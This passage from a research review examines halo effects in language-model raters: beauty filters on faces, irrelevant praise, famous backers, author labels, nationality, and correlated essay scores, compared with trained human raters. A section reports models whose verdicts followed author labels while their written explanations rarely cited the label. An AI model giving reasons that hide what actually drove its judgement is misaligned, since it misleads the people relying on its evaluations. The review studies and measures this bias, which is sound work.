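In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested seven openly available models, with 4 to 13 billion weights, on photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. The models saw one face at a time and had to choose between two descriptions, such as "confident" and "insecure". The researchers put each question in four orders, with three random seeds, and averaged the answers. On 33 pairs of a good and a bad trait, the filter made a statistically significant difference in 92.6% of tests on average (the abstract gives 94.8%). In nearly all of those, the models chose the good trait more often for the filtered face.

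These percentages measure how often a difference was detectable, not how large the halo effect was. With 462 faces in each version, even a small difference can be detected. The models also had only a face to judge from and no neutral answer to choose, so this is the weak version of the halo effect.

People had rated the same photographs for an earlier study, *What is beautiful is still good*. According to Digital Camera World's *Do AI beauty filters also affect how intelligent you think people are?*, the 2,748 raters rated the filtered faces higher overall for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness. The models erred in the same direction. The results do not show whether the models or the people had the larger bias, because the people used a seven-point scale and the models chose between two words.

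Kramer (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, had ChatGPT choose the more attractive, dominant or trustworthy face in 360 pairs. Its choices matched human ratings in more than 85% of the pairs, as Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds*. In another part of the study, ChatGPT and 63 people rated 40 faces for attractiveness. ChatGPT's ratings correlated at about 0.52 with the people's average. When it rated the faces again, its two sets of ratings correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people.

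Kramer tested for a halo effect by asking ChatGPT which person looked more intelligent, more sociable and more confident in pairs where it had already picked the more attractive face. Dolan writes that ChatGPT chose the attractive face for at least one of the three traits in 92.5% of pairs. Choosing at random for each trait would give 1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%. If the three choices were independent, 92.5% would correspond to picking the attractive face about 58% of the time for each trait. The true preference could be much stronger if ChatGPT tended to give the same answer to all three questions. Kramer's abstract reports that ChatGPT judged attractive faces to be more confident, intelligent and sociable, so the effect may well be substantial, but the 92.5% figure is poor evidence of that. The comparison with people covers agreement about faces, not the size of the halo effect.

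*Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026), a poster at the Association for Psychological Science's 2026 convention, reported that AI "consistently rated attractive faces more favorably" on traits such as intelligence and trustworthiness. The abstract includes no model names, figures or human comparison, so it adds little beyond another result in the same direction.

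Kramer suspects that the bias came from the text accompanying pictures online, which may describe attractive people in flattering terms. The bias may also have come from human feedback. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that people comparing AI-generated images ranked those with more attractive faces higher, and that this bias carried over into models of human preference.

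None of this establishes that an attractive face would raise a résumé's score. In people, the effect can disappear when they have better information to judge by. In *A beautiful face is good when we're judged by others*, participants had good, bad or neutral information about the people they rated. That information dominated their judgments, and attractiveness made no significant difference. *Perceptions of Academic Malpractice are not Always Biased by Halo Effects* reports no substantial halo effect when participants saw a face with a written case of misconduct. But Landy and Sigall's raters had the whole essay and still penalised the unattractive author.

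A human recruiter's rating of one candidate can also depend on other candidates' photographs. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, had 570 American adults evaluate job candidates. Those who had seen other candidates with highly attractive AI-generated faces rated the same set of real people as less hireable. A model that receives each application in a separate request has no earlier faces for comparison, but one that ranks a batch of applications might show the same contrast effect. To measure the halo effect of looks itself, an experimenter could attach filtered and unfiltered photographs of one person to the same résumé, send each version to a model in a separate request, and have people rate the same applications.

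## Good and bad attributes, famous endorsers and author labels

A halo cue can be as short as one sentence. Researchers have tested models with a remark about an unrelated quality, the name of a famous investor, and a line stating who wrote a text. They gave none of these tasks to people, so the results cannot show whether models or human raters are more biased. Most of the models predate GPT-5, one of the newer models that *From Text to Insight* found barely susceptible.

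### A good or bad word about something else

Malberg and colleagues based their halo test on a procedure Lachman and Bass published in 1985. A model reads a short business scenario and rates one attribute of an asset from 1 to 7. In a separate request, it rates the same attribute after reading a version that also describes a different attribute of the asset as good or bad. In an invented example, a purchasing manager rates how punctually a supplier delivers, with or without a sentence praising the supplier's website. GPT-4o filled in the details for 200 scenarios, five times each, which gave 1,000 pairs of texts. The models could reason in writing before choosing a rating.

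Written out, the benchmark's score for each pair is

*m* = *k* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂) / max(*a*₁, *a*₂),

where *a*₁ is the rating without the extra description and *a*₂ is the rating with it. The factor *k* is 1 or −1, so that a move in the direction of the cue counts as positive. The table gives each model's average.

| Developer | Halo scores |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.46; GPT-4o mini 0.37; GPT-4o 0.33 |
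| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B 0.40, 70B 0.39, 8B 0.39; Llama 3.2 3B 0.39, 1B 0.14 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 0.33, Pro 0.20; Gemma 2 9B 0.27, 27B 0.15 |
| Microsoft | WizardLM-2 8x22B 0.53, 7B 0.34; Phi-3.5 0.52 |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 0.39, Large 0.31 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku 0.38 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 72B 0.37 |
| 01.AI | Yi-Large 0.42 |

The published average of 0.34 appears to include the program that chose at random. Without it, the 20 models average 0.35. Size made almost no difference among most of the Llama models, which scored 0.39 with 3 billion weights and 0.40 with 405 billion. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, failed to choose an option in a third of the benchmark's tests. Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Pro are better candidates for real resistance, because they scored 0.15 and 0.20 and were capable for their time.

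Malberg and colleagues pooled the good and bad descriptions into one score, so the results do not show which had more effect. Averaging that score separately for each could also mislead, because a fall scores higher than a rise of the same size. If 7 is always the best rating and a model answers 4 without the cue, a rise to 5 scores 0.20 and a fall to 3 scores 0.25. A rise to 7 scores 0.43 and a fall to 1 scores 0.75. A model that reacted equally to praise and criticism would therefore seem to react more to criticism. A fair comparison needs the mean change in points for each direction.

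Of the short cues, this one comes closest to the textbook definition of a halo effect, since a known attribute influences the rating of another. But the two attributes were independent only if GPT-4o chose them well. The researchers checked ten tests for each bias by hand, mainly to see whether the inserted text followed the instructions. In the invented example, a supplier with a good website may really be better run and more punctual. If the scenario gives little other information about punctuality, a manager could reasonably raise the rating a little. Part of the 0.35 may therefore be sensible guesswork, as in the weak version of the halo effect. Adding the supplier's delivery record to both texts would make it easier to tell bias from sensible guesswork, because the website should then hardly matter.

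### Famous backers

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested whether a famous name would change a language model's assessment of a business. They described two clothing companies, one selling children's clothes by subscription and the other selling sustainable clothes to millennials, and asked the model to judge, from an investor's viewpoint, which was more likely to succeed. They added the sentence "Peter Thiel backs this model" to the prompt, or the same sentence with the name Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi. Thiel is a well-known technology investor, Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Kazemi, one of the paper's authors, served as the unknown backer.

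The researchers ran each version 20 times and used the probability the model assigned to each answer. The results for Thiel and Musk differed by 0.6 percentage points. The result for Kazemi was 12.7 points below Thiel's and 13.2 below Musk's. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2,57) = 19.25, well above the roughly 3.2 needed for conventional significance.

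Camuffo and colleagues do not name the model they used for this test. It was probably GPT-4o, which they used to study how much answers vary when the same request is repeated. Over 100 identical requests, the probability of choosing the children's business ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. With probabilities that high, a change of 13 points would usually leave the model's choice the same.

All 60 answers concern the same two businesses, so the F value is weak evidence about any others. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 7.6 points between runs within each condition. The 12.7-point gap is 1.7 times that standard deviation, which reflects only the model's own noise.

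Changing only the wording can also have an effect this large. When Camuffo and colleagues asked which business "has the greater likelihood of success" instead of which was "more likely to succeed", the result moved by 16.5 points. The results for Thiel and Musk were close, which is some evidence that fame was responsible. But only one unknown name was tested, and it suggests a different ethnic background from the other two. Testing several famous and several unknown names, matched for apparent origin, would separate the effect of fame from the other effects of a name.

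There is no published result for a version without a backer, so the famous names may have raised the rating, the unknown name may have lowered it, or both. The sentence is also ambiguous, because the question mentions two business models and "this model" could mean either.

Camuffo and colleagues call the result a halo effect, arguing that fame is irrelevant to the quality of a business model. But their question was about success. A wealthy backer brings money and contacts, and a company that has convinced an experienced investor may well have better prospects, so a careful human analyst might make the same adjustment. In another test, without any backers, the researchers asked which of the two descriptions was better written. Adding the endorsements to that question would be a much stronger test, since Thiel's backing doesn't change how well a description is written.

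Camuffo and colleagues recommend removing names when identity is not part of what the rater should judge. They tested neither this remedy nor an instruction to ignore the backer. Removing the name would keep it from influencing the score, but it would not show whether a model that sees the name can disregard it. They also advise against using language models for hiring and performance evaluation, where someone has to be accountable for the decision.

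### Labels on answers and stories

Raters have less reason to rely on an author label, because they have the author's whole text. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts and asked which was better. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of explanations for lay readers from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a made-up label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field." Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

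The researchers define the verdict shift rate as the proportion of verdicts that change after the swap. What their tables give is slightly different: how much more often the model chose the first text when it carried one label than when it carried the other. If *x* is the proportion of pairs in which the verdict followed the favoured label, and *y* is the proportion in which it followed the other label, then

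proportion of changed verdicts = *x* + *y*,
published shift = *x* − *y*.

The published figure is the better measure of a halo effect because it shows the direction of the shift and random changes tend to cancel out. The proportion of verdicts that changed is at least as large as this figure. The table shows the shifts for stories, in percentage points.

| Model | Written in 2025 rather than 1950 | Human rather than AI author | Educated rather than uneducated author |
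|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

These effects are large, given that the labels do not change the story itself. Qwen3 chose whichever story had the "educated" label in at least 74 of the 100 pairs. Models also tended to prefer authors labelled as old to those labelled as young, by 7 to 29 points where figures for stories are available. Labels for sex and ethnicity had little effect. The shifts for sex ranged from about 6 points in favour of women to 4 in favour of men, and those for Black and white authors were small and went in both directions. With 100 pairs, even a shift of 6 points has a standard error of at least 2.4, so some of these could be chance. Evidently, adding a label is not enough by itself to change a verdict.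 Developers may have trained their models harder against discrimination by sex and race than by education, but the experiment did not test the cause.

A forced choice can make a small bias look large. Suppose that the differences in quality between paired texts, as the model judges them, follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. If one label is worth δ more than the other, the published shift will be

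2Φ(δ/σ) − 1,

where Φ is the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given point. A shift of 16 points then requires labels that differ in value by 0.2 standard deviations, and a shift of 74 requires 1.1. If the two stories in most pairs are about equally good, σ is small and a slight preference can decide most verdicts. These results therefore cannot predict how many points a label would add to a rating on a ten-point scale. The published comparisons also lack a condition without labels, so they do not show how much of the effect came from a bonus for "educated" and how much from a penalty for "uneducated".

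Some of the labels are fair evidence about the quality of the explanatory answers. An answer from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right about a detail that the model cannot check. GPT-4o preferred answers with an expert label to answers from an unknown source by 18 points, compared with 7 points for an ordinary human label. The preference for experts could be a sensible response to a credible source or excessive deference to authority. A researcher could distinguish the two by attaching the expert label to an answer with an obvious mistake, where deferring to the label would clearly be an error.

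The labels' influence is harder to justify for stories, because there is no fact to check and an author's schooling hardly matters once the judge has read the story. If the models had been making reasonable inferences, the labels should have mattered more for factual answers than for stories, but the average shift was about 18 points for the answers and 23 for the stories. Of these labels, the education label on stories is therefore the strongest evidence of a halo effect. The preference for human authors over AI is less clear evidence, because it may come from a specific prejudice against machine writing rather than a good general impression of people.

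### Whether a model mentions the label

Marioriyad and colleagues also measured how often a model referred to the label in its explanation, which they call the cue acknowledgment rate. This rate was close to zero for stories. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points towards stories labelled as new, and GPT-4o's shifted by 16 points, but none of either model's explanations mentioned the date.

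Averages can understate how often explanations leave out a label that affected the verdict, because they include verdicts that the label did not affect. Qwen3 mentioned education in 26 of its 200 explanations for stories (13%). The label determined both verdicts in at least 74 pairs, which account for at least 148 explanations. Even if all 26 mentions were among those, 122 of the 148 (82%) gave other reasons for a choice that had depended on the label.

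A test that relies on written reasons, like Kim and colleagues' test of hobbies and photographs, would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for new stories. Here too, the request put the verdict before the explanation. Asking for the reasons first might change them, though a model could still not mention the label.

Mentioning a label is also different from admitting its influence. With the explanatory answers, Qwen3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations and Gemma 3 in 25%, but their choices shifted by only 3 points and 0 points, so they may have mentioned ethnicity without using it. In other cases, the models mentioned a label and still followed it. Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations of answers, and its choices still shifted by 37 points. The figures for Qwen3 were 57% and 32 points.

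A better measure would be the number of explanations that gave the label as a reason for the choice, counting only pairs in which swapping the labels changed the verdict. The same count for pairs with unchanged verdicts would show how often the model cites labels even when swapping them makes no difference to the verdict.

### Authors from China and the United States

Nationality labels had a different pattern. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, used 4,800 short statements written by four models on 24 political, social and health topics. The same four models then rated their agreement with each statement as a percentage under ten conditions, giving 192,000 ratings. One condition named no source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, to a language model,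 or to one of the four models by name.

Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given. Attributing a statement to "a person" or "an LLM" changed it by less than one point, and agreement rose slightly for OpenAI's o3-mini. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. The largest overall fall was 6.2 points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a model from a Chinese company. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek and by 14.2 for Grok 2, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It fell by 2.6 points for o3-mini and by 4.5 for the French company Mistral's model, though the fall for Mistral's model was not statistically significant.

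The effect depended heavily on the topic, whereas a national prejudice working as a negative halo would lower ratings of anything a Chinese author wrote. Germani and Spitale found no visible penalty for Chinese authors on the environment. On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. On healthcare, they found a penalty for Americans, especially in Grok 2.

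Germani and Spitale conclude that the models assume people share their government's position and judge the statement from that expected viewpoint. For example, DeepSeek rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0% was that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's agreement with a call for universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American, and the reason it gave was that the proposal did not match the American system.

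If so, the models were partly judging whether the opinion fits its supposed author. That is stereotyping and a mistake about the task, but it does not require an unfavourable general impression of the author. In these examples the models also disclosed their use of the label, unlike the judges of stories. A similar change occurred when the supposed author was a model. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement that Grok 2 had written about Taiwan fell from 50% with no source to 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author.

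The ratings measure agreement, so they are weak evidence about quality scores, since a teacher can disagree with an essay and still give it a high mark. The scale also made favourable effects hard to detect, because agreement that starts at 95% can rise by only five points. The expected-viewpoint explanation may not account for every fall, because Chinese authors also received lower agreement on public health and COVID-19 policy. A direct test would attribute statements that support the Chinese government's position to Chinese, French and American authors. If the models judge by the expected viewpoint, agreement should hold steady or rise for the Chinese author, whereas a general prejudice against Chinese authors would lower it.

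## Essay scores on several criteria from twelve models and trained raters

A misleading impression can also come from the work itself, without an experimenter adding a photograph or a label. A marker who enjoys an essay's opening may score its argument, structure and grammar all a little too high. Researchers can't calculate a halo shift in this case, because there is no version of the essay without its opening to compare. They measure between-criteria halo, which is the excess correlation among one rater's scores. This kind of halo harms feedback most, because a student whose five scores all reflect one impression can't tell from them which skill to practise.

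### How to compute it

The calculation begins with a prediction of every score. Sunkavalli makes the predictions with a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It assumes that a score depends on the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion, and otherwise on chance. For essay *n*, rater *j* and criterion *i*,

log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = θₙ − αⱼ − δᵢ − τₖ.

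Here *P*ₖ is the probability that the rater gives a score of *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next score down. θₙ is the quality of the essay, αⱼ is the rater's severity, δᵢ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from *k* − 1 to *k*. Sunkavalli's version has one more term because each model scored every essay several times. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the scores together, which is called calibration.

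For each combination of essay, rater and criterion, the fitted equation gives an expected score *E* and a standard deviation *s* around it. The standardised residual compares the actual score *x* with the expected one:

*z* = (*x* − *E*) / *s*.

If the equation predicts 6.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8 and the rater gives 8, the residual is +1.5. The last step takes one rater's residuals, correlates them across essays for each pair of criteria, and averages the results:

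halo of rater *j* = average of corr(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₘ) over all pairs of criteria *i* and *m*.

Five criteria make ten pairs. The table shows invented residuals for one rater, four essays and three criteria.

| Essay | Content | Organisation | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| B | +0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| D | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Content correlates at .60 with organisation and at .80 with grammar, while organisation and grammar correlate at 0. This rater's halo is the average of the three correlations, .47. The rater scored essay A higher than expected on every criterion and essay D lower. If the rater had judged each criterion separately, an unexpectedly high content score would do little to predict the grammar score, and the average correlation would be close to zero.

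Harshness alone doesn't give a rater a high value, because the equation already accounts for severity. The bonus for essay A and the penalty for essay D both raise the statistic, so it cannot show whether bad impressions have more influence than good ones.

The equation treats correlated residuals as halo, but some of the correlation may have other causes. A rater who has good reasons to think more highly of an essay than the other raters do will have positive residuals on every criterion. A rater who avoids both ends of the scale will score weak essays too high and strong essays too low on every criterion, which also makes the residuals correlate. Some skills also overlap, and a single number for quality cannot describe an essay with strong grammar and vocabulary but weak content. The equation removes the true halo that comes from overall quality, but not the true halo that comes from some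 criteria being more closely related than others.

Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, looked for a different sign of halo in people. If high marks are harder to earn for correct language than for completeness, a rater who judges by a general impression will still tend to give the same mark for both. Eckes and Jin used an extended Rasch model to sort trained raters of a German language exam into those whose marks reflected such differences and those whose marks did not. In a set of essays scored on nine criteria, 3 of the 12 raters may have shown illusory halo. But the extended model fitted the scores no better than the ordinary one, and the method works only when the criteria differ in difficulty.

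### The first comparison with people

Sunkavalli, an independent researcher, fixed the hypotheses and the main analyses before collecting any scores, and published the audit in August 2026. The audit covers 2,377 essays. Of these, 977 are Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored on five criteria from 0 to 200 points each. The other 1,400 are English essays from ASAP, a collection released for a scoring competition in 2012. Twelve models from four developers scored each essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable partway through and scored only the Portuguese essays. The models returned all of an essay's scores in one reply of at most 100 tokens (pieces of words), which left no room to write out their reasoning first.

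The table shows the results for the Portuguese essays. The third column gives each model's average total relative to the human scores, on the exam's scale of 0 to 1,000.

| Model | Between-criteria halo | Average relative to human scores | Correlation with human totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 2 Lite | .49 | −23 | .50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .38 | +30 | .50 |
| Qwen3 32B | .38 | −55 | .49 |
| Nova Pro | .38 | −63 | .51 |
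| Nova Lite | .25 | −148 | .47 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | .22 | −127 | .55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .22 | −147 | .56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .20 | −189 | .53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .19 | −137 | .52 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .16 | −40 | .53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .15 | −101 | .51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .15 | −56 | .51 |

Halo varied threefold among models that agreed with human scores to nearly the same degree. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the average score closest to the human average, but also the most halo. A school that chose a model by agreement or average score, the usual checks, could therefore end up with the least informative sub-scores of the twelve models.

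Newer model versions did not consistently show less halo. Halo fell from .38 to .16 between the two Llama models but rose from .25 to .49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. It changed little between versions of Anthropic's Claude models. *From Text to Insight* reported that newer models were barely susceptible to halo effects, but these figures do not suggest that this is also true of halo between criteria.

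The twelve models' halo averaged .264. For a human baseline, Sunkavalli used ASAP essay sets 7 and 8, in which two trained raters had scored each essay on several criteria. The raters' halo was between .00 and .07 on set 7 and .26 on set 8, and .148 when pooled. The preregistered hypothesis was that the models' halo would exceed the raters' by more than .10. The difference was .116, which is .016 above that threshold.

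That result is weak, partly because the pooled baseline averages two very different situations. Against the raters of set 8 alone, eight of the twelve models had less halo. The comparison also set Portuguese essays scored on the exam's five criteria against English essays scored on different criteria, so the equation may have removed more of the real overlap between skills from one group than from the other. On the Portuguese essays, the human scores had a halo of .48, higher than every model's except Nova 2 Lite's. Those scores are also a poor baseline, because they come from unidentified markers on practice websites and there is only one set per essay.

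### The same essays on the same criteria

To remove the mismatch, Sunkavalli had the 11 remaining models score the 700 essays in sets 7 and 8 on the criteria the human raters had used. Each set had a single calibration that covered both model and human scores.

| Essay set | Models, range | Models, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07 to .36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
| Set 8 | .27 to .58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

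The direction reversed for these essay scores, with the median model showing less halo than either human rater on both sets. On set 7, no model showed more halo than either rater. On set 8, only Nova Pro and Qwen3 32B showed more than the less halo-prone rater, and neither exceeded the other rater. Each set has 350 essays, so chance variation among essays is too small to explain the gap between the median model and the human raters.

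The human halo figures had also changed, because the scores defining each essay's quality now came from a different group of raters. The scores being tested for halo were the same as before, but the raters' halo went from almost none to .36 and .47 on set 7, and from .26 to .53 and .59 on set 8.

Sunkavalli reports this dependence without deriving it, but a simplified version of the calculation shows how it can arise. When the calibration includes only two raters, each supplies half of the evidence about quality. Half of a rater's general impression of an essay then counts as quality and disappears from the residuals. Among 13 raters, only a thirteenth of it disappears. Suppose that each rater's general impressions have variance *h*, that the errors on single criteria have variance *e*, and that all of these are independent. With *J* raters and *D* criteria, the residuals correlate at about

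[*h*(1 − 1/*J*) − *e*/(*JD*)] / [*h*(1 − 1/*J*) + *e* − *e*/(*JD*)].

If *h* and *e* are equal and there are four criteria, the correlation for the same rater is .27 with two raters and .47 with thirteen.

This can account for only part of the change. By the same formula, a rater with a halo of .035 in a pair would reach about .22 in a pool of 13, well below the .36 and .47 on set 7. The rest may come from views that the two people shared and the models did not, such as liking vivid description, or from a different use of the scale. When only people are in the calibration, an impression they share counts entirely as quality. In the joint calibration, which has 11 models and 2 people, about 11/13 of that impression remains in the people's residuals and counts as halo. For an impression shared by all the models, only about 2/13 remains in the models' residuals.

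The joint calibration therefore tends to make people look more prone to halo than models, even if both groups rely on shared impressions equally. Calibrating each group separately, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does for ratings of summaries, avoids this imbalance but measures each group against its own idea of quality. Giving the two groups equal weight in the joint calibration would be fairer, and using quality estimates from a separate expert panel would be better still.

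Sunkavalli concludes only that there is no credible evidence of more halo in models than in trained people, and leaves the question open until someone repeats the same-essay comparison with a preregistered plan. One reason is that the result is sensitive to calibration. Another is that the check was added after the first result was known, because a reviewer had pointed out the mismatch. If the first comparison had favoured the models, perhaps nobody would have asked for a second. The comparison also has only two human raters per set, too few to represent trained raters in general.

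### How earlier scores affect later ones

Part of a model's halo effect may come from the order in which it generates scores. When a model returns five scores in one reply, each score becomes part of the input for the next, so a low mark for content may lower the mark for structure that follows.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order and in a single output. When an earlier score was above 5 out of 10, the later scores were much higher on average. This alone is weak evidence of a halo effect, since a coherent summary may well be fluent too.

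A second experiment avoids that difficulty. Stureborg and colleagues moved coherence to different places in the list of criteria and compared GPT-4's coherence scores with those of experts. The rank correlation was .400 when coherence came first, .391 when second, .359 when third and .368 when last. The summaries and the criterion were the same throughout, so the order of the questions must have affected the scores, unless the differences arose by chance. The drop in correlation was small, and the published figures have no margins of error. The later scores could also have been less accurate for reasons other than the influence of earlier ones.

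GPT-4 also gave somewhat different scores when it rated one criterion at a time. Agreement between its separate and joint scores was .51, where 1 is perfect, compared with .59 between repeated runs of the same request. Stureborg and colleagues recommended asking for only one criterion per output.

### A separate request for each criterion

After the main audit, Sunkavalli tested that advice. Six of the cheaper models scored 125 of the Portuguese essays, with a separate request for each of the five criteria. Median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six models improved. The test was exploratory and included none of the larger models.

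Extra randomness could lower the correlation without reducing reliance on a general impression. Random errors in five separate requests are independent, whereas an error in a single reply can carry over to the scores that follow. Randomness may explain part of the fall from .31 to .16, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. If the influence of the general impression had stayed the same, the rest of the variation in the residuals would have had to grow to about 2.4 times its former size to produce that fall.

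When each criterion is scored in a separate request, the model never sees its other scores, whereas an instruction such as "score each criterion independently" leaves the earlier scores in the context and relies on the model to disregard them. The improvement from separate requests therefore doesn't show whether a model could follow such an instruction. Separate requests also don't protect against earlier scores that a person includes in the prompt.

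Separate requests also cannot remove an impression that comes from reading the essay. The model still reads the whole essay each time, so clumsy grammar may lower its score for logic even when the request doesn't mention grammar. The remaining .16 could reflect such impressions, real overlap between the criteria, or one of the other causes of correlated residuals.

Eckes and Jin describe a 2015 design in which Lai and colleagues gave each criterion to a different rater. The results suggested less illusory halo than when one rater scored everything, but the design costs more, and different raters can still be swayed by the same feature of an essay. With a model, scoring each criterion separately takes only extra requests, but the same model does all the scoring.

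### What separate scores are worth

Lower halo is useful only if the separate scores describe real differences between skills. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, tested whether they do with 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English. GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B scored ten aspects of each essay, such as accuracy, fluency and logicality, with a separate request for each aspect. The reference scores came from 12 trained raters, selected from 80 for their consistency.

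When the researchers asked the models for only one overall score, that score also correlated strongly with the reference scores for individual aspects. A high correlation on each aspect therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell the aspects apart, since the model could be repeating one general judgment for all ten.

Bannò and colleagues proposed a harder test, in which raters must identify the aspects on which a learner does clearly better or worse than his or her own average. A rater who gives every aspect the same score cannot do this. The models tended to identify relative weaknesses better than a single trained rater did on several aspects, while the human raters were better at identifying relative strengths. The models' separate scores therefore contained information about individual skills. The comparison is not quite even, because the human raters had given each essay an overall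 score first, which may have influenced their aspect scores, whereas the models judged every aspect afresh.

In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared the accuracy of models judging each criterion in a separate request with that of models judging all the criteria together. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge 1,021 pieces of work from nine data sets both ways. They measured how often the verdicts matched human ones, but did not measure halo. Of the 27 comparisons (three models on nine data sets), 16 showed differences reliably smaller than five percentage points, 7 were inconclusive, and only 4 showed a clear difference, two in each direction.

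Judging all the criteria together raised Luna's accuracy on essays by learners of English by 5.9 points, from 14.1%, and Gemini's by 6.1, from 29.8%. These were the two largest differences, and the only ones that remained significant after the standard correction for 27 comparisons. DeepSeek's accuracy on the same essays fell by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Judging each criterion separately took nearly five times as many requests and cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.

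Part of the gain may come from Luna scoring less severely. Its scores for these essays were 1.28 levels too low on average with separate requests and 1.05 levels too low with joint judging. Its accuracy also became more similar across the criteria, falling from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion but rising from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax, from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology.

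This could happen if the scores pulled each other towards a common level that was closer to the human scores on most criteria. Writing skills tend to be correlated, so a score influenced by the others can be more accurate on average even as it hides a learner's particular weakness. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test this explanation. Computing the residual correlations for both sets of Luna's verdicts would show whether halo rose along with accuracy.

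## Warnings and training given to human raters

A warning about the halo effect does not protect people from it. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort found this in 1981 when they told participants about the effect before they rated someone, and reported it in "The Halo Effect Revisited: Forewarned Is Not Forearmed". This fits Nisbett and Wilson's finding that students did not notice how their liking for a teacher had changed their other ratings. Raters learn from a warning that halo effects exist, but not whether one has changed a particular score, in which direction or by how much.

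Research on workplace ratings has focused mainly on longer forms of instruction. The oldest, rater error training, teaches people to recognise common rating errors and avoid them.

### Teaching raters to avoid halo

The simplest training is little more than a warning. Borman (1975), in *Effects of Instructions to Avoid Halo Error on Reliability and Validity*, tested a short lecture on 90 low- and middle-level managers. The lecture defined halo, showed what it looks like in a set of scores, and advised the managers not to cluster their ratings. *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) reports that the managers' ratings then showed less halo, but other researchers did not get the same result when they lectured students. Some group discussions lasting two hours also failed to reduce halo. Workshops in which people practised rating filmed performances reduced it most consistently.

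Pulakos ran a 90-minute workshop of this kind. The trainer told students that the manager in a film was a "very good interviewer". The students then watched him talk with a difficult subordinate and rated him on five seven-point scales, and the trainer wrote their ratings on a flip chart. The trainer told students who had given high marks throughout because of the remark that they had committed halo error. The group then discussed how to avoid it, for example by looking for both good and bad points and ignoring what others had said about the person.

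The trainer's remark was a halo cue, but Pulakos used it only for teaching. She tested whether the training worked by measuring between-criteria halo, as did the other researchers who tested error training in this period. Their results therefore don't show whether an irrelevant fact about the person being rated would still influence trained raters.

Training that reduced halo did not reliably make ratings more accurate. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1979) had 123 students rate filmed performances in two jobs, some of them after error training. The training significantly reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs, and did not improve accuracy. In *Effects of Rater Training: Creating New Response Sets and Decreasing Accuracy*, Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that training could lower accuracy. A response set is a habit of filling in a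 form a certain way whatever the content. For example, raters who learn that similar scores look like a mistake can simply make their scores less similar.

### How spreading scores apart can make them worse

The two practice films in Pulakos's workshop show when this habit helps and when it does harm. Fourteen experts had rated the managers in the films, and their average ratings served as the true scores.

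| Scale | First manager | Second manager |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring the interview | 3.31 | 2.79 |
| Establishing rapport | 3.69 | 1.50 |
| Resolving conflict | 5.69 | 2.07 |
| Developing the subordinate | 6.08 | 2.71 |
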